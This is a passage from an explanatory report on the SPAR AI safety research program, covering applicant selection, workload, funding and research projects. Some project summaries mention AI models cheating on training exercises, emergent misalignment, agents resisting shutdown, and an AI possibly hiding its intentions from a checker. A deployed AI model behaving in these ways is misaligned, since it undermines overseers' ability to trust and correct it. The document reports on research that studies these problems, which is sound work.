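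A better test would be to mix proposals from both rounds, remove the dates and have the same reviewers judge them all, with the mentors' qualifications attached. If the reviewers would accept the weakest successful proposals from Spring 2026 about as often as the weakest from Fall 2025, then SPAR kept the same standard. Biosecurity proposals would have to be assessed separately, because the earlier round had nothing to compare them with. Kairos presumably still has the proposals, so a few reviewers could do this in a week or two.

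## How are applicants chosen, and what are their chances?

Each SPAR mentor chooses their own mentees, with no admissions committee. The mentor decides what to ask applicants, whom to interview and whom to accept, and may reject everyone. An applicant's chances therefore depend a great deal on which projects they apply to.

### From the application form to the offer

Applicants answer a set of general questions once and then apply to individual projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* asks for specifics in the general answers. Applicants with machine learning experience should describe the models and tools they have used, and those who follow the field should name papers that shaped their interests.

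Mentors can add questions about their own projects, and these usually take longer to answer. SPAR recommends that applicants who propose an experiment explain why it is worth running, what data it would produce, how to interpret the data, and how the result would help make AI safer.

Mentors often start choosing before the deadline. According to an older version of its website, SPAR sends each mentor a table of applicants early in the application period, and the mentor can begin interviewing straight away. In its Fall 2025 call for mentees, SPAR (2025) said that most mentors reviewed applications as they came in. A few projects were due to start before the round, so their mentors focused on applications from the first two weeks. Someone who applies on the last day may be competing for the remaining places.

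The mentor then draws up a shortlist and may interview the people on it. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), the blogger yeedrag describes applying to five SPAR projects for Fall 2025. Two of the projects had no application questions of their own. The written part took about eight hours, and two mentors followed up with half-hour interviews, mostly about the project and what yeedrag had written about it.

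Some mentors also set applicants a task. The LessWrong post *honest take on ai safety programs* describes one from Santiago Aranguri, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire. The task concerned Aranguri's method for amplifying differences in a model's outputs, and Aranguri encouraged applicants to try it on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The applicant who wrote the post was rejected but kept working on the idea, which became a paper at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

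The last step is harder to follow from outside. The same applicant says that SPAR matches people to projects using preference rankings, and that good candidates can go unmatched. At about this point, yeedrag received an email saying that every project had turned the application down. Both mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then wrote to ask whether yeedrag had got in, and were surprised by the answer. They had apparently misunderstood how selection worked. After yeedrag contacted Kairos, the organizers found yeedrag a place.

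SPAR does not seem to have published its rules for matching applicants with mentors. If mentors submit ranked lists and SPAR's staff or software turns them into offers, mentors still judge the applicants, but a mentor who misreads the instructions can lose someone they wanted. An applicant who is rejected after a good interview has reason to ask the mentor about it.

Applicants can also receive more than one offer. SPAR's older advice to mentees set no limit on the number of projects, but an organizer would check on anyone whose commitments totaled more than 30 hours a week. SPAR also warned applicants that they might have to accept a project at short notice.

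### The odds of getting in

In Fall 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. Teams averaged about four mentees. A mentor who chose four people from 249 would have accepted 1.6 percent of them, while the mentor with five applications could have taken nearly everyone. SPAR puts a badge on projects with few applications but warns that the badge attracts applicants, so the places can fill quickly. It also says famous mentors and organizations tend to draw the most applicants.

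Across all projects, yeedrag puts the acceptance rate for the round at around 18 percent. Kairos counted 309 mentees, which implies roughly 1,700 applicants. Mentors had accepted about 40 percent in the first round at Berkeley. In Spring 2026, more than 400 mentees were chosen from 2,400 applications, a rate of 17 percent or slightly more, almost the same as in the previous round.

Applicants' chances were probably much lower in Fall 2026 than in Fall 2025. If Kairos accepted 550 of its 6,000 applicants, the rate was about 9 percent, half the rate a year earlier.

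MATS is still harder to get into, but the gap has narrowed. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 4.3 percent of applicants in Summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage, down from 33 percent of applicants in Summer 2022. In Summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants, a little over 5 percent.

### Does it help to apply to more projects?

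SPAR encourages people to apply to as many projects as they have time for. It supports this advice with figures from Fall 2025, when 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects got onto at least one, compared with 20 percent of those who applied to three to five and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten.

To interpret these figures, suppose that each application succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that all *n* applications fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. SPAR gives only ranges for *n*, so the table uses the midpoint of each range to solve for *p*. The last column gives the values of *p* at the two ends of the range.

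| Projects applied to | Accepted onto at least one | Assumed *n* | Implied *p* | *p* at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 1.5 | 9% | 7–13% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 4 | 5% | 4–7% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 8 | 5% | 4–6% |

People who applied to more projects got in more often, but they seem to have succeeded less often per application. If each application had a 9 percent chance, about 52 percent of the people who sent eight would have got in, compared with the 33 percent that SPAR reports for the whole group. Using midpoints exaggerates the difference if most people in the first group sent two applications and most in the last group sent only six. But quite a few people probably applied to a single project, so some of the difference is likely real.

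One reason is that the outcomes are not independent. Every mentor sees the same general answers, and a candidate who impresses one mentor is likely to impress others. Suppose half of all applicants have a 15 percent chance with each application and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average chance for one application is 8 percent. If everyone sends eight applications, 73 percent of the stronger half and 8 percent of the weaker half get in, or 40 percent overall. The simple model with *p* at 8 percent would predict 49 percent. So the success rate per application can appear to fall as people apply more, even if those who send many applications are as strong as those who send few.

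The figures also cannot show how much a sixth or seventh application would help. People who apply to many projects are probably keener and may have more time or a wider range of skills, so some would have had a better chance than average with a single application. On the other hand, someone writing eight sets of answers may rush them or run out of suitable projects. SPAR could learn more by randomly choosing half of the people who have applied to only one or two projects and sending them a reminder to try three more. If that half got in more often than the other half, the extra applications would be the likely reason.

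For an individual, SPAR's advice is probably still right. Mentors judge each application separately, so the only drawback of sending another is the time it takes, which is not trivial. Suppose another application takes two hours and succeeds 5 percent of the time. For someone who has already sent five, it adds about four percentage points to the chance of getting in, so applicants in that position would spend around 50 hours in total for each extra person who gets a place. A sixth application is much more attractive if the project has no application questions of its own or closely matches something the applicant has already done.

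The advice would help less if everyone followed it. If every applicant applied to twice as many projects, mentors would have twice as many applications to read but hardly any more places to offer. The projects that would benefit most are those that would otherwise have found nobody suitable. In Fall 2025, most people did not apply widely. If the overall acceptance rate was 18 percent, at most a quarter of applicants can have applied to six or more projects, because a larger share would have raised the overall rate above 18 percent.

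### What mentors look for

For technical projects, mentors usually want strong programming, knowledge of machine learning and some feel for how models behave. For policy projects, they care most about writing. Projects can also have narrower requirements, such as a certain programming language, economics, or experience with fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). SPAR suggests searching the project list for terms such as "PyTorch" (a software library for machine learning) or "law" to find mentors who ask for a skill the applicant already has. Mentors may choose a less impressive applicant who can start work in the first week over a very able one who lacks the required skill.

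SPAR recommends the ARENA curriculum to technical applicants and suggests that policy applicants write about AI policy in a class paper or on a blog. It also welcomes less obvious backgrounds and skills, including philosophy and fluency in several languages.

SPAR does not require research experience but says it is always an advantage. This advantage matters more when mentors turn away four out of five applicants. A mentor choosing between two people who meet the stated requirements may prefer the one who has already written a paper.

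On its older page for mentees, SPAR said it expected most of them to be relatively new to research, though projects often needed a solid foundation in programming and machine learning. In later calls for applications, including the one for Spring 2026, it said only that many had no research experience. "Many" could mean 60 or 200 of the 309 mentees in Fall 2025. Neither SPAR nor Kairos appears to have published how many mentees in any round had done research before, or how the acceptance rate for applicants with research experience compared with the rate for those without it.

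Applicants' own accounts are too few to fill the gap. Before applying, yeedrag, a SPAR mentee, had researched red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) at an insurance company and was first author of a conference paper outside AI safety. Yeedrag also received offers from two full-time fellowships, Astra and ERA, in the same season. People who write publicly about fellowship applications are probably more experienced and committed than the average applicant, so yeedrag may not be typical.

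A thin résumé does not rule an applicant out, even at MATS. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is a first-person account by someone who joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team with no machine learning experience on their résumé. It is reasonable for a beginner with good programming or writing skills to apply to SPAR, especially to a less popular project, but they will probably compete with people who have done research before.

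### Mentors or a central office?

When mentors choose applicants, they can look for the skills a project needs. They are also more likely to put effort into supervising people they picked themselves, which matters in a program that does not pay them. The main disadvantage is repeated work. If someone applies to six projects, six mentors may read the same general answers. A mentor who spent five minutes on each of 249 applications would need almost 21 hours, while SPAR's minimum of two hours a week adds up to only 26 hours over a whole round.

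MATS used to work in a similar way, with each stream reviewing its own applicants, and moved to central review in summer 2026. MATS (2026) describes how the new process handled about 2,200 people:

1. Applicants gave their background, chose broad research tracks and took a screening test graded by a language model.
2. A language model scored the materials of those who passed. For empirical research, the score combined research, technical and soft skills. The top 600 or so went on.
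3. These applicants chose particular streams, and each stream ranked the people who had applied to it. About 120 received offers, and about 63 others went on a waiting list.

Mentors still made the final choice for their streams, but they no longer had to consider the 1,600 people who never reached the third stage. Central review also saved applicants time. Under the earlier process, yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on applications to individual streams. If those 1,600 people would each have spent 13 hours on stream applications, they saved about 21,000 hours in total. Most would probably have spent less time than yeedrag, but even a third of that would be a large saving.

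It is less clear whether central review finds better researchers. MATS compared the information in fellows' applications with the ratings mentors later gave them. In three successive groups, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings. This fits yeedrag's experience, in which a perfect score of 600 did not lead to an offer, while acquaintances with 480 or 500 got in.

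These results probably understate how useful applications are. MATS has ratings only for people it accepted, who had already done well in selection. A coding test might screen out hopeless candidates but still be useless for ranking the good ones. Even so, a central office cannot expect to predict very precisely which accepted fellows will do best.

MATS had already centralized part of its review one round earlier and saw no visible jump in quality. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds. Mentors may partly judge fellows against their own expectations, so the average could stay flat even if the fellows improved. MATS had no ratings yet for the summer 2026 fellows when it did the analysis, so the best evidence for central review is still the time it saves.

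A single score also hides differences between kinds of research. Interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams working on the control and oversight of AI systems gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking with the central score. Where the two differ, the mentors may have noticed something the score misses, or they may be ranking more or less at random. To tell which, MATS would have to see how the applicants those mentors chose performed.

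Central filtering can also happen before applicants know whether any project appeals to them. MARS, another mentored research program, filters people with a general application before asking them about particular projects. One applicant, yeedrag, passed the first stage and then found none of the projects appealing. At SPAR, people see the projects first and apply only to those they want.

With 6,000 applicants in a round, SPAR could use a light version of the MATS system, in which staff remove only the weakest applications and mentors choose from the rest. At MATS, streams almost never ranked the people with the lowest central scores, even among the 600 who reached the last stage. SPAR would need different standards for technical and policy applicants, and mentors would need a way to look through the applications staff removed. Otherwise staff could reject a biologist with little programming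 experience before the one mentor who needed a biologist saw the application.

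## What happens during the three months?

Research in the Spring 2026 round ran from February 16 to May 16. It started ten days after the last applicants heard whether they had been accepted.

Even the mentors' newest proposals were more than ten weeks old when work started. AI research moves quickly, so a team would do well to check first whether someone else has since answered its question. The long lead time is still an improvement on the hurried first round in 2023.

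### How much research fits into thirteen weeks

SPAR mentees usually work 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over thirteen weeks. Someone working full-time would work 520. In January 2026, SPAR's home page gave the range as 5 to 40 hours a week, although its announcement for the same round said that projects typically take 5 to 20. The home page may have gone up to 40 because a few mentors wanted someone full-time.

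Meetings and paperwork use up some of these hours. The last column of the table assumes an hour and a half of meetings a week, plus ten hours over the whole round for reports and a poster.

| Hours a week | Total over 13 weeks | Equivalent in 40-hour weeks | Hours left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 1.6 | about 35 |
| 10 | 130 | 3.3 | about 100 |
| 20 | 260 | 6.5 | about 230 |
| 40 | 520 | 13 | about 490 |

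On these assumptions, a mentee who works 20 hours a week puts in four times as many hours as one who works five, but has more than six times as many left for research.

In 35 hours, someone could review the literature on a narrow question, run an existing test on a few more models, or draft one section of a policy report, but they would not have time to learn an unfamiliar method as well. In 230 hours, a mentee who already has the basic skills could carry out a small study, including finding a flaw in the first version of the experiment and redoing it. A mentee working on policy could compare how several countries regulate the same thing and write up the results.

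Mentees with few hours also get fewer attempts. If a bug ruins an experiment, a full-time researcher can fix it and try again the next morning, while a mentee who works only on Saturdays loses a week. That mentee has 13 working days in the round, compared with 65 for the full-time researcher. Projects with long computations suit part-time work better, because a model can train all week while the mentee is at work or in class.

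A larger team can make up for short hours if the work divides easily. SPAR said on an older page that a project could receive from 5 to 100 hours of work a week in total. Over thirteen weeks, 100 hours a week comes to 1,300 hours, two and a half times what one full-time researcher would work. The Spring 2025 project on economic risks from advanced AI had 17 mentees. It was an overview, so different people could write about different risks. A single experiment would be much harder to divide among 17 people, because most of them would be waiting for someone else's code.

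### A week on a project

Mentors decide how their teams work, but SPAR has set some general expectations. On an older page, SPAR asked mentees to keep in touch between regular meetings through a service such as Slack or Discord and to have some system for tracking tasks. Teams had to find their own meeting times.

A mentee who works ten hours a week might spend an hour with the team, half an hour with the mentor, and two evenings and most of a Saturday on their own part of the project. In the half hour with the mentor, the mentee needs to resolve anything that would hold up the next eight hours of work, so it helps to send results and questions in advance.

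Teams can divide the work by skill, as the crisis bargaining team did with its separate technical and governance mentees, or give everyone the same kind of task on a different model or country. Dividing by skill lets people do what they are good at, but a delay in one part can stop the others. Parallel tasks are safer for a team of beginners with unpredictable schedules.

Some mentees are on more than one team. At least twelve people in the Spring 2025 Demo Day program were on two or more projects, and one was on three. Three projects at the minimum of five hours each take 15 hours a week, well below the 30 hours at which SPAR's organizers used to check whether someone could keep up, but all three teams would expect that person at their weekly meetings.

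### Reports and staff

In 2023, SPAR's organizers had little idea which projects were going off track. In its 2025 advertisement for mentors, SPAR asked teams for a midterm and a final report, with an optional poster session, so that everyone would have something to show for the project. For Spring 2026, it told mentors that it required regular written reports to make sure mentees made steady progress.

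Reports let a small staff follow more than a hundred projects with little effort. But if the first one comes halfway through, a team that went wrong in its second week may already have lost a month. A mentee working five hours a week then has only about 32 hours left, including meetings. A team can also hide a problem in a report, perhaps without meaning to, by listing everything it has done and saying little about whether any of it worked. Someone who talks to the mentees is more likely to notice the problem.

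Kairos has been adding staff for this purpose. In late 2025, it looked for a part-time contractor, at $25 to $45 an hour, to run workshops, help organize Demo Day and meet participants one-on-one (*Contractor, Supervised Program for Alignment Research*). Its mid-2026 job advertisement, *SPAR Research Manager*, describes a much larger role at $130,000 to $190,000 a year. Research managers would check in with mentors throughout the round, help them narrow their projects to a manageable size and deal with difficulties involving mentees. They would also have brief individual chats with mentees, follow up on problems revealed by midterm feedback and organize monthly events.

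Kairos hoped to have a research manager by the end of July, which was too late for Spring 2026. It announced its new funding after receiving the Fall 2026 applications, and at that point still described hiring dedicated research managers as a plan.

Suppose two research managers shared 500 mentees and 130 mentors. A fifteen-minute chat with every mentee would take each manager about 63 hours, and a monthly half-hour call with every mentor would add about 33 hours a month. They could do both and still have time for the teams in trouble, but they could not read everyone's code or judge every experiment, so a mentor who is confidently wrong about the research might go unnoticed.

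In 2023, one overworked student handled most of the email. More staff would ease that problem, but the program has grown so much that each staff member may have no more time per project than that student had.

### Money for projects, but not for mentees

SPAR had no computing budget in its first round, but it now gives projects grants of up to $30,000. Few projects can have received the maximum. Giving it to all 137 projects listed for Spring 2026 would have cost $4.1 million. SPAR gave the two teams studying crisis bargaining $3,000, or $600 per mentee.

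MATS offered each fellow in its ten-week autumn 2026 round a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or about $18,000 in all, while a SPAR team of three with the largest possible grant would have $10,000 per person. That is plenty for many projects, especially as part-time mentees have less time to use it, but a mentor who wants to train large models would probably need other funding.

SPAR does not appear to have paid mentees in any round up to Spring 2026. On its older page, SPAR said it was exploring ways to fund participants but told them not to expect any funding for the current round. In mid-2026, Kairos was still considering stipends, and it does not seem to have announced any for Fall 2026.

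MATS paid its autumn fellows $5,000 a month, roughly $29 an hour for a 40-hour week. Paying 500 SPAR mentees at that rate for ten hours a week would cost about $1.9 million per round, and two rounds would use about 15 percent of Kairos's new funding for a year. Kairos could afford this, but it would be a substantial expense, and SPAR already has far more applicants than places. The best argument for stipends is that they would let people with little money give up some paid work and spend more hours on a project. Kairos could get much of that benefit for less by paying only those who need it, as AI Safety Camp has tried to do.

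### Where part-time remote work goes wrong

The easiest mentee accounts to find are the testimonials on SPAR's home page. Kushal, who worked on a project called "Information Safety", recommends SPAR as the best place to get started in research. Harry, the only mentee on a project about training AI agents not to resist being switched off, calls SPAR a "foot in the door". SPAR chose these quotations, so they probably leave out mentees whose projects failed. Some of the most candid published criticism of a round is in SPAR (2023), where the Berkeley organizers listed their own mistakes.

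A project can become vulnerable when a mentor takes on other work. Noah, who worked on the overview of economic risks, praises a mentor for sharing contacts and being available for individual meetings even after starting an important new job. Another mentor might not have stayed involved. The project's two mentors had 22 mentees across two projects that round, so a weekly half-hour meeting with each mentee would have taken them a combined 11 hours a week.

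If a mentor disappears for two weeks, the team loses guidance for about 15 percent of the round. Experienced mentees may manage, but beginners may spend the time on something the mentor would have told them to drop. A second mentor can fill the gap, but only five of the 43 projects at the Spring 2025 Demo Day had one. SPAR does not seem to have published rules for when a mentor leaves for good.

Mentees can drop out or fall behind too. If one of three equally committed mentees leaves halfway through, the team loses a sixth of its planned hours. It may lose a larger share of its results if nobody else understands that person's code. Spring rounds also overlap with exams at many universities, just when teams need to finish their analysis and write it up. SPAR's older advice was to tell the team as soon as a problem comes up, which gives the mentor time to reassign tasks or narrow the question.

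SPAR does not appear to have published completion or dropout rates for any round. About 93 percent of the projects offered for Spring 2025 reached Demo Day, which suggests that few collapsed entirely. But teams could present unfinished work, and a project could reach Demo Day after losing half its mentees. Kairos probably has the figures, since it could count how many accepted mentees contributed to the midterm and final reports. It would be particularly useful to know whether people who commit to five hours a week drop out more often than those who commit to twenty, since a smaller commitment is easier to keep but also means they have less invested in the project.

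Time zones are difficult for any remote team and worse for a part-time one. When it is 8 p.m. in London in April, it is noon in California and 3 a.m. in Singapore. Full-time researchers could meet at the start or end of the working day, but mentees with jobs or classes are mostly free in the evenings, which don't overlap. A team spread this widely may be able to meet only on weekends. Otherwise it has to rely on written updates, and a simple question can take a day to answer. Mentors can avoid the problem by choosing people in nearby time zones, though this would be unfair to good applicants who live far from most mentors.

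### Demo Day and after

Time zones are also a problem for Demo Day. In 2025, SPAR held the event on a Sunday from 10 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. California time. The career fair started at noon, which was 12:30 a.m. in Delhi and 3 a.m. in Singapore. In the next round, Kairos counted mentees in 55 countries, so no single time would suit everyone. Two shorter sessions would help, if enough employers agreed to attend both.

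The 2025 event had an hour for viewing projects, an hour of short talks and a ninety-minute career fair, which listed eight organizations, including METR, MATS and the interpretability company Goodfire. A guest who tried to see all 43 projects in the first hour would have had less than a minute and a half for each, so mentees who want a particular researcher to notice their work should probably write to them beforehand. The event is open to the public, so mentees can also invite people from outside SPAR.

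SPAR offered $7,000 in prizes: $2,000 each for the best poster and best talk, and $1,000 each for the second- and third-place posters and the second-place talk. Only a few of the roughly 165 mentees could win, and some would have had to share a prize with their team, so the prizes did little to make up for the lack of pay. They may still have encouraged teams to explain their work clearly.

After May 16, the Spring 2026 teams could continue without the program's deadlines. They could use the time to finish an analysis or respond to criticism from Demo Day, but members who had planned for only three months might have to leave. Mentors can also propose an ongoing project for another round, which SPAR has suggested as a way to add new members.

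Some mentees come back as mentors. Five names on the list of mentees at the Spring 2025 Demo Day also appear among SPAR's mentors for Spring 2026. One is Joel Christoph, who apparently also planned AI Safety Camp's project on training permits.

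## What do participants research, and what has come of it?

In 2023, most SPAR projects were about technical alignment. By Fall 2025, more than 30 of its roughly 80 projects were on AI policy, which SPAR described as a substantial increase in their share. For Spring 2026, SPAR opened the program to any work, including biosecurity, that might help the arrival of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) go well.

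SPAR labels each of the 137 projects on its Spring 2026 list by subject. Most projects have more than one label, so the rows below overlap.

| Label | Projects | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy or governance label | 39 | 28% |
| Alignment | 32 | 23% |
| Evaluations | 20 | 15% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 14% |
| AI security | 19 | 14% |
| Biosecurity | 13 | 9% |
| AI welfare | 6 | 4% |

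Policy projects made up more than a third of the total in Fall 2025. Their share has since fallen if only projects labeled as policy are counted, but it is about the same, at 34 percent, if the eight projects labeled "AI strategy" but not policy are included. The number of policy projects grew either way.

People who work on AI welfare ask whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what to do if they might. Arvo Munoz Moran of the research group Rethink Priorities wanted mentees to test a statistical model that combines expert evidence into a probability that an AI system is conscious. Two other teams would study whether AI systems should be able to own money and how they might become legal persons.

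A few projects are harder to categorize. Alex Mark proposed studying how Japan's samurai lost their position after 1868, as a guide to how humanity might gradually lose influence to AI. Allen Lu wanted to build tests of how AI models reason about animal welfare.

### Biology without a laboratory

SPAR normally excludes laboratory work, which is hard to do in a remote program. A mentor in another country cannot watch how a beginner handles samples, and few laboratories would admit someone with no connection to their institution. Even a mentee who got access to a nearby laboratory could spend much of the three months on safety training and approvals.

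The biosecurity projects therefore rely on computers, documents and conversations. Seven of the 13 also have a policy label. Several are about companies that make custom DNA and can screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. Janika Schmitt of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio proposed comparing this screening with three to five older control systems, such as those for explosives and the ingredients of illegal drugs, to judge whether screening is likely to work. Anemone Franz wanted to find out what Chinese companies do.

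Gary Abel of Fourth Eon Bio took up a weakness in screening. Software that looks for close matches to known threats can miss a new sequence that has the same function as one of them. Abel's team would test whether AI models trained on biological data, which can predict a protein's structure and function, catch more of these cases. Mentees can measure how well such a model sorts existing data, but someone else would have to confirm in a laboratory what an unfamiliar protein does.

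The rule matters less for projects on preparedness. James Montavon of Blueprint Biosecurity wanted to identify the places where cleaner indoor air would slow a pandemic most, and design incentives for the people who run those places. That work requires data on buildings and disease, many phone calls and some economics.

### What project lists can tell us about the field

In December 2026, Garg collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of SPAR, MATS, AI Safety Camp and Pivotal, another research fellowship. Garg tagged each with research themes and analyzed them together to see what the field was training its next researchers to do. Garg regards each project as a bet, because a mentor spends time on a question in the hope that it will matter, and some newcomers who work on it may stay with the subject for years.

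Counting themes is a sensible start, though the results depend on what counts as one entry. Each entry on SPAR's list is one project, with three or four part-time mentees on average. A MATS stream can have several mentors and several full-time fellows, with each fellow on a different project. Counting a stream as one entry, like a SPAR project, gives the MATS fellows too little weight.

Projects in the same program also differ in size. The largest of the roughly 50 projects at the Spring 2025 Demo Day had 15 percent of the mentees.

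A few mentors can also shift the shares by proposing many projects. Charles Martinet, Aaron Scher and Anemone Franz together proposed 14 of the 39 policy projects for Spring 2026. Without those 14, policy would have made up 20 percent of the list instead of 28 percent, even if everyone thought it just as important.

The projects' labels can also mislead. Jaehyuk Lim and Caleb Maresca's project on making language models easier to interpret is labeled "Economics of AI", which must be a mistake or refer to something that its summary leaves out. Assigning the themes afresh, as Garg did, avoids this kind of error but still requires judgment when a project fits several themes. Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun, for example, wanted to detect harmful intentions inside a model and stop it before it acted, which is alignment, interpretability and control (keeping a model safe even if it has bad aims).

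Such lists also favor questions that suit newcomers working from home. A mentee can study the internals of a small language model on a rented computer, but cannot easily inspect the security of a company's data center. A large share of interpretability projects may therefore mean that mentors think the subject is important, or only that it is convenient. Comparing the lists with the work of full-time researchers at the same organizations would help show which explanation is right.

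### Can people catch an AI model's mistakes?

Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind had found that people and an AI model could check facts better together than either could alone. In a Fall 2025 SPAR project, Jain and fifteen coauthors tested whether this held for a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports that it barely did.

The idea depends on people and models making different mistakes. If a model is unsure about a question that a person finds easy, the person should answer it. This could help people supervise advanced AI, because a second AI model might have the same blind spots as the one it is checking.

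The team compiled 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets, covering expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, stating its confidence each time, and the team used its most common answer. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions, with three to five people per question. The team left out one dataset because the model got 98.3 percent of it right. It used 40 percent of the remaining questions to set its rules for combining answers and the other 952 to test them.

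The model answered 68.9 percent of those questions correctly, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9 percent right. The best rules for choosing between them reached 69.3 percent, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone.

A much larger gain was possible. The people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a perfect rule would have reached about 78 percent. But the rules relied on confidence, and the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

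Even the gain of four questions may be luck. The team estimated that a study of this size had a 5.4 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. A standard test has a 5 percent chance of finding an effect when none exists, so the study could hardly distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

The team also tried to help people answer the questions on which the model was least confident, and kept 122 of these for testing. In one version, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, which beat the model's 37.7 percent by less than one question.

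People improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model itself answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second gain could easily be due to chance. The model was right on 37.7 percent of these questions, so about two thirds of the overall improvement came from people adopting its correct answers.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied on the model too much. The numbers alone are weak evidence for this, because a correct suggestion would help even a perfectly careful person more than a wrong one, and people's accuracy did not fall where the model was wrong. The team's closer look at individual answers is more persuasive. It found that people tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and that they used the suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions.

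In another version, the model split each question into smaller ones, almost nine on average, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, but the model passed only 0.5 percent of the smaller questions in that dataset to people, so it must have answered nearly all of them itself. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points, although that figure comes from at most about 15 questions.

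Splitting the questions did not help detect deception. Given a conversation in which an AI system offered gardening advice and might have been hiding something, the model generated questions about gardening but none about the key issue, whether the system was behaving suspiciously.

These results come from one model, GPT-5-mini, and from people without special training. Experts might have caught more of the model's mistakes in science. But GPT-5-mini was a small model even in 2025, and untrained people would probably add less to a stronger model's answers.

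Jain was the lead and corresponding author. Most of the fifteen others, who were at universities from Tokyo and Sydney to Princeton, were presumably mentees. The team was very large for SPAR, but the work was easy to divide because there were nine datasets to prepare and three versions of the task for people to do. The acknowledgments credit SPAR with funding and help with recruitment, and say the project "would not have existed without them."

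The team was still using its survey tools in March 2026, though the round had officially ended on December 20, 2025. It then released the paper as a preprint, knowing that two steps of the analysis had broken ties differently, which affected 14 questions. The team left the correction for the next version because it would have needed new data.

Jain also proposed a follow-up for Spring 2026 on how people and AI models could identify harmful conversations together. This was a good choice of subject because, in the first study, people and the model differed most in the kinds of deception they noticed. People were better at recognizing manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats.

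### Small changes in training with wide effects

Several projects for Spring 2026 started from the finding that a language model trained further on a narrow set of examples can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It worries developers because they cannot test a model in every situation, and the training examples may look harmless.

Niels Warncke of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering, proposed a systematic study of how training a model to show one trait affects its other traits. The team would write sets of example conversations in which an assistant shows a single trait, such as caution, a taste for risk, flattery or blunt honesty. It would train a copy of a model on each set, then test every copy for all the traits. If training a model to flatter people also made it less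 cautious, the team would know that the two traits were linked inside the model. With enough pairs of traits, it could see whether they group together as they do in familiar human characters or in unexpected ways.

Other mentors proposed work on inoculation prompting, a remedy that Anthropic already used. If a model keeps cheating on programming exercises during training, the developer adds an instruction to cheat to the exercises, so the model learns to cheat when asked rather than in general. The developer removes the instruction after training.

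Maxime Riche and Daniel Tan wanted to find the drawbacks of this method and, if possible, fix them. With Victor Gillioz, they also proposed looking for simple ways to predict when it works. One known side effect is that the model gets worse at following instructions, which Warncke planned to address by training only some of the model's layers.

A beginner can take on a piece of this research because each experiment follows the same steps: write the examples, train a small model, and run the tests. Mentees can also work on different traits at the same time. The main risk is misinterpreting the results, since a link between two traits in one small model might disappear in a larger one or depend on how a mentee worded the examples. Repeating the experiment with a second model and with examples written by someone else would be an easy way to check.

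### How could governments check an agreement on AI?

Other mentors worked on what governments would need if they agreed to limit AI development but did not trust each other to comply. Seven projects for Spring 2026 are about governing the chips used for AI, and Aaron Scher and Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed five of them. Together with related security projects, the seven cover most of what an inspector would have to do.

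An inspector would first have to know where the chips are. Aidan O'Gara of Oxford proposed finding out how well anyone can locate them today. Scher wanted to work out how an international body could monitor chip factories so that new chips would be counted too.

An agreement might also restrict what the chips are used for, allowing companies to run existing models but not to train more powerful ones. Rahman asked whether an inspector could distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as weather simulation or cryptocurrency mining, even when the operator tries to disguise the training.

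Another of Scher's projects would make training impractical, so that there would be no need to recognize it. Chips would communicate at full speed within a group, but only slowly with chips outside it. A model could still answer questions over the slow connections, because text takes up very little data. But training one large model on many groups requires repeatedly combining what each has learned, which would take too long over those connections.

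If the model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Training might require thousands of exchanges, but operators can compress the data or exchange it less often. The team would have to find a limit low enough to stop a determined cheater but high enough for ordinary use.

An inspector might also want to confirm that a company is running the model it declared. The inspector could rerun a recorded question on the declared model and compare the answers, but the same model can give slightly different results on another machine or when it is handling more requests at once. A company that had swapped the model could blame mismatched answers on this variation.

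Roy Rinberg of Harvard planned to trace where the variation comes from, and Yogev Bar On of the company Attestable proposed removing much of it. Computers round off decimal numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, as long as they stay within the range the computer can store. Bar On's team would convert the model's main calculations to whole numbers while trying to lose as little quality as possible.

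Pascal Berrang of the University of Birmingham chose a different method, in which a company would prove cryptographically that its model matches a reference copy without revealing the weights. This would help governments check a rival's model without needing the rival to hand it over.

Policy and engineering depend on each other here, because a treaty needs tests that engineers can perform and governments will accept. The weakness of dividing the subject into three-month projects is that someone still has to combine the results. Scher was well placed to do this, with three of the projects on specific mechanisms and a fourth that let mentees choose a question related to the institute's work.

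### Results that are not papers

Most of these projects could produce a paper, but SPAR teams also have other goals, and for some mentors a paper would be a distraction.

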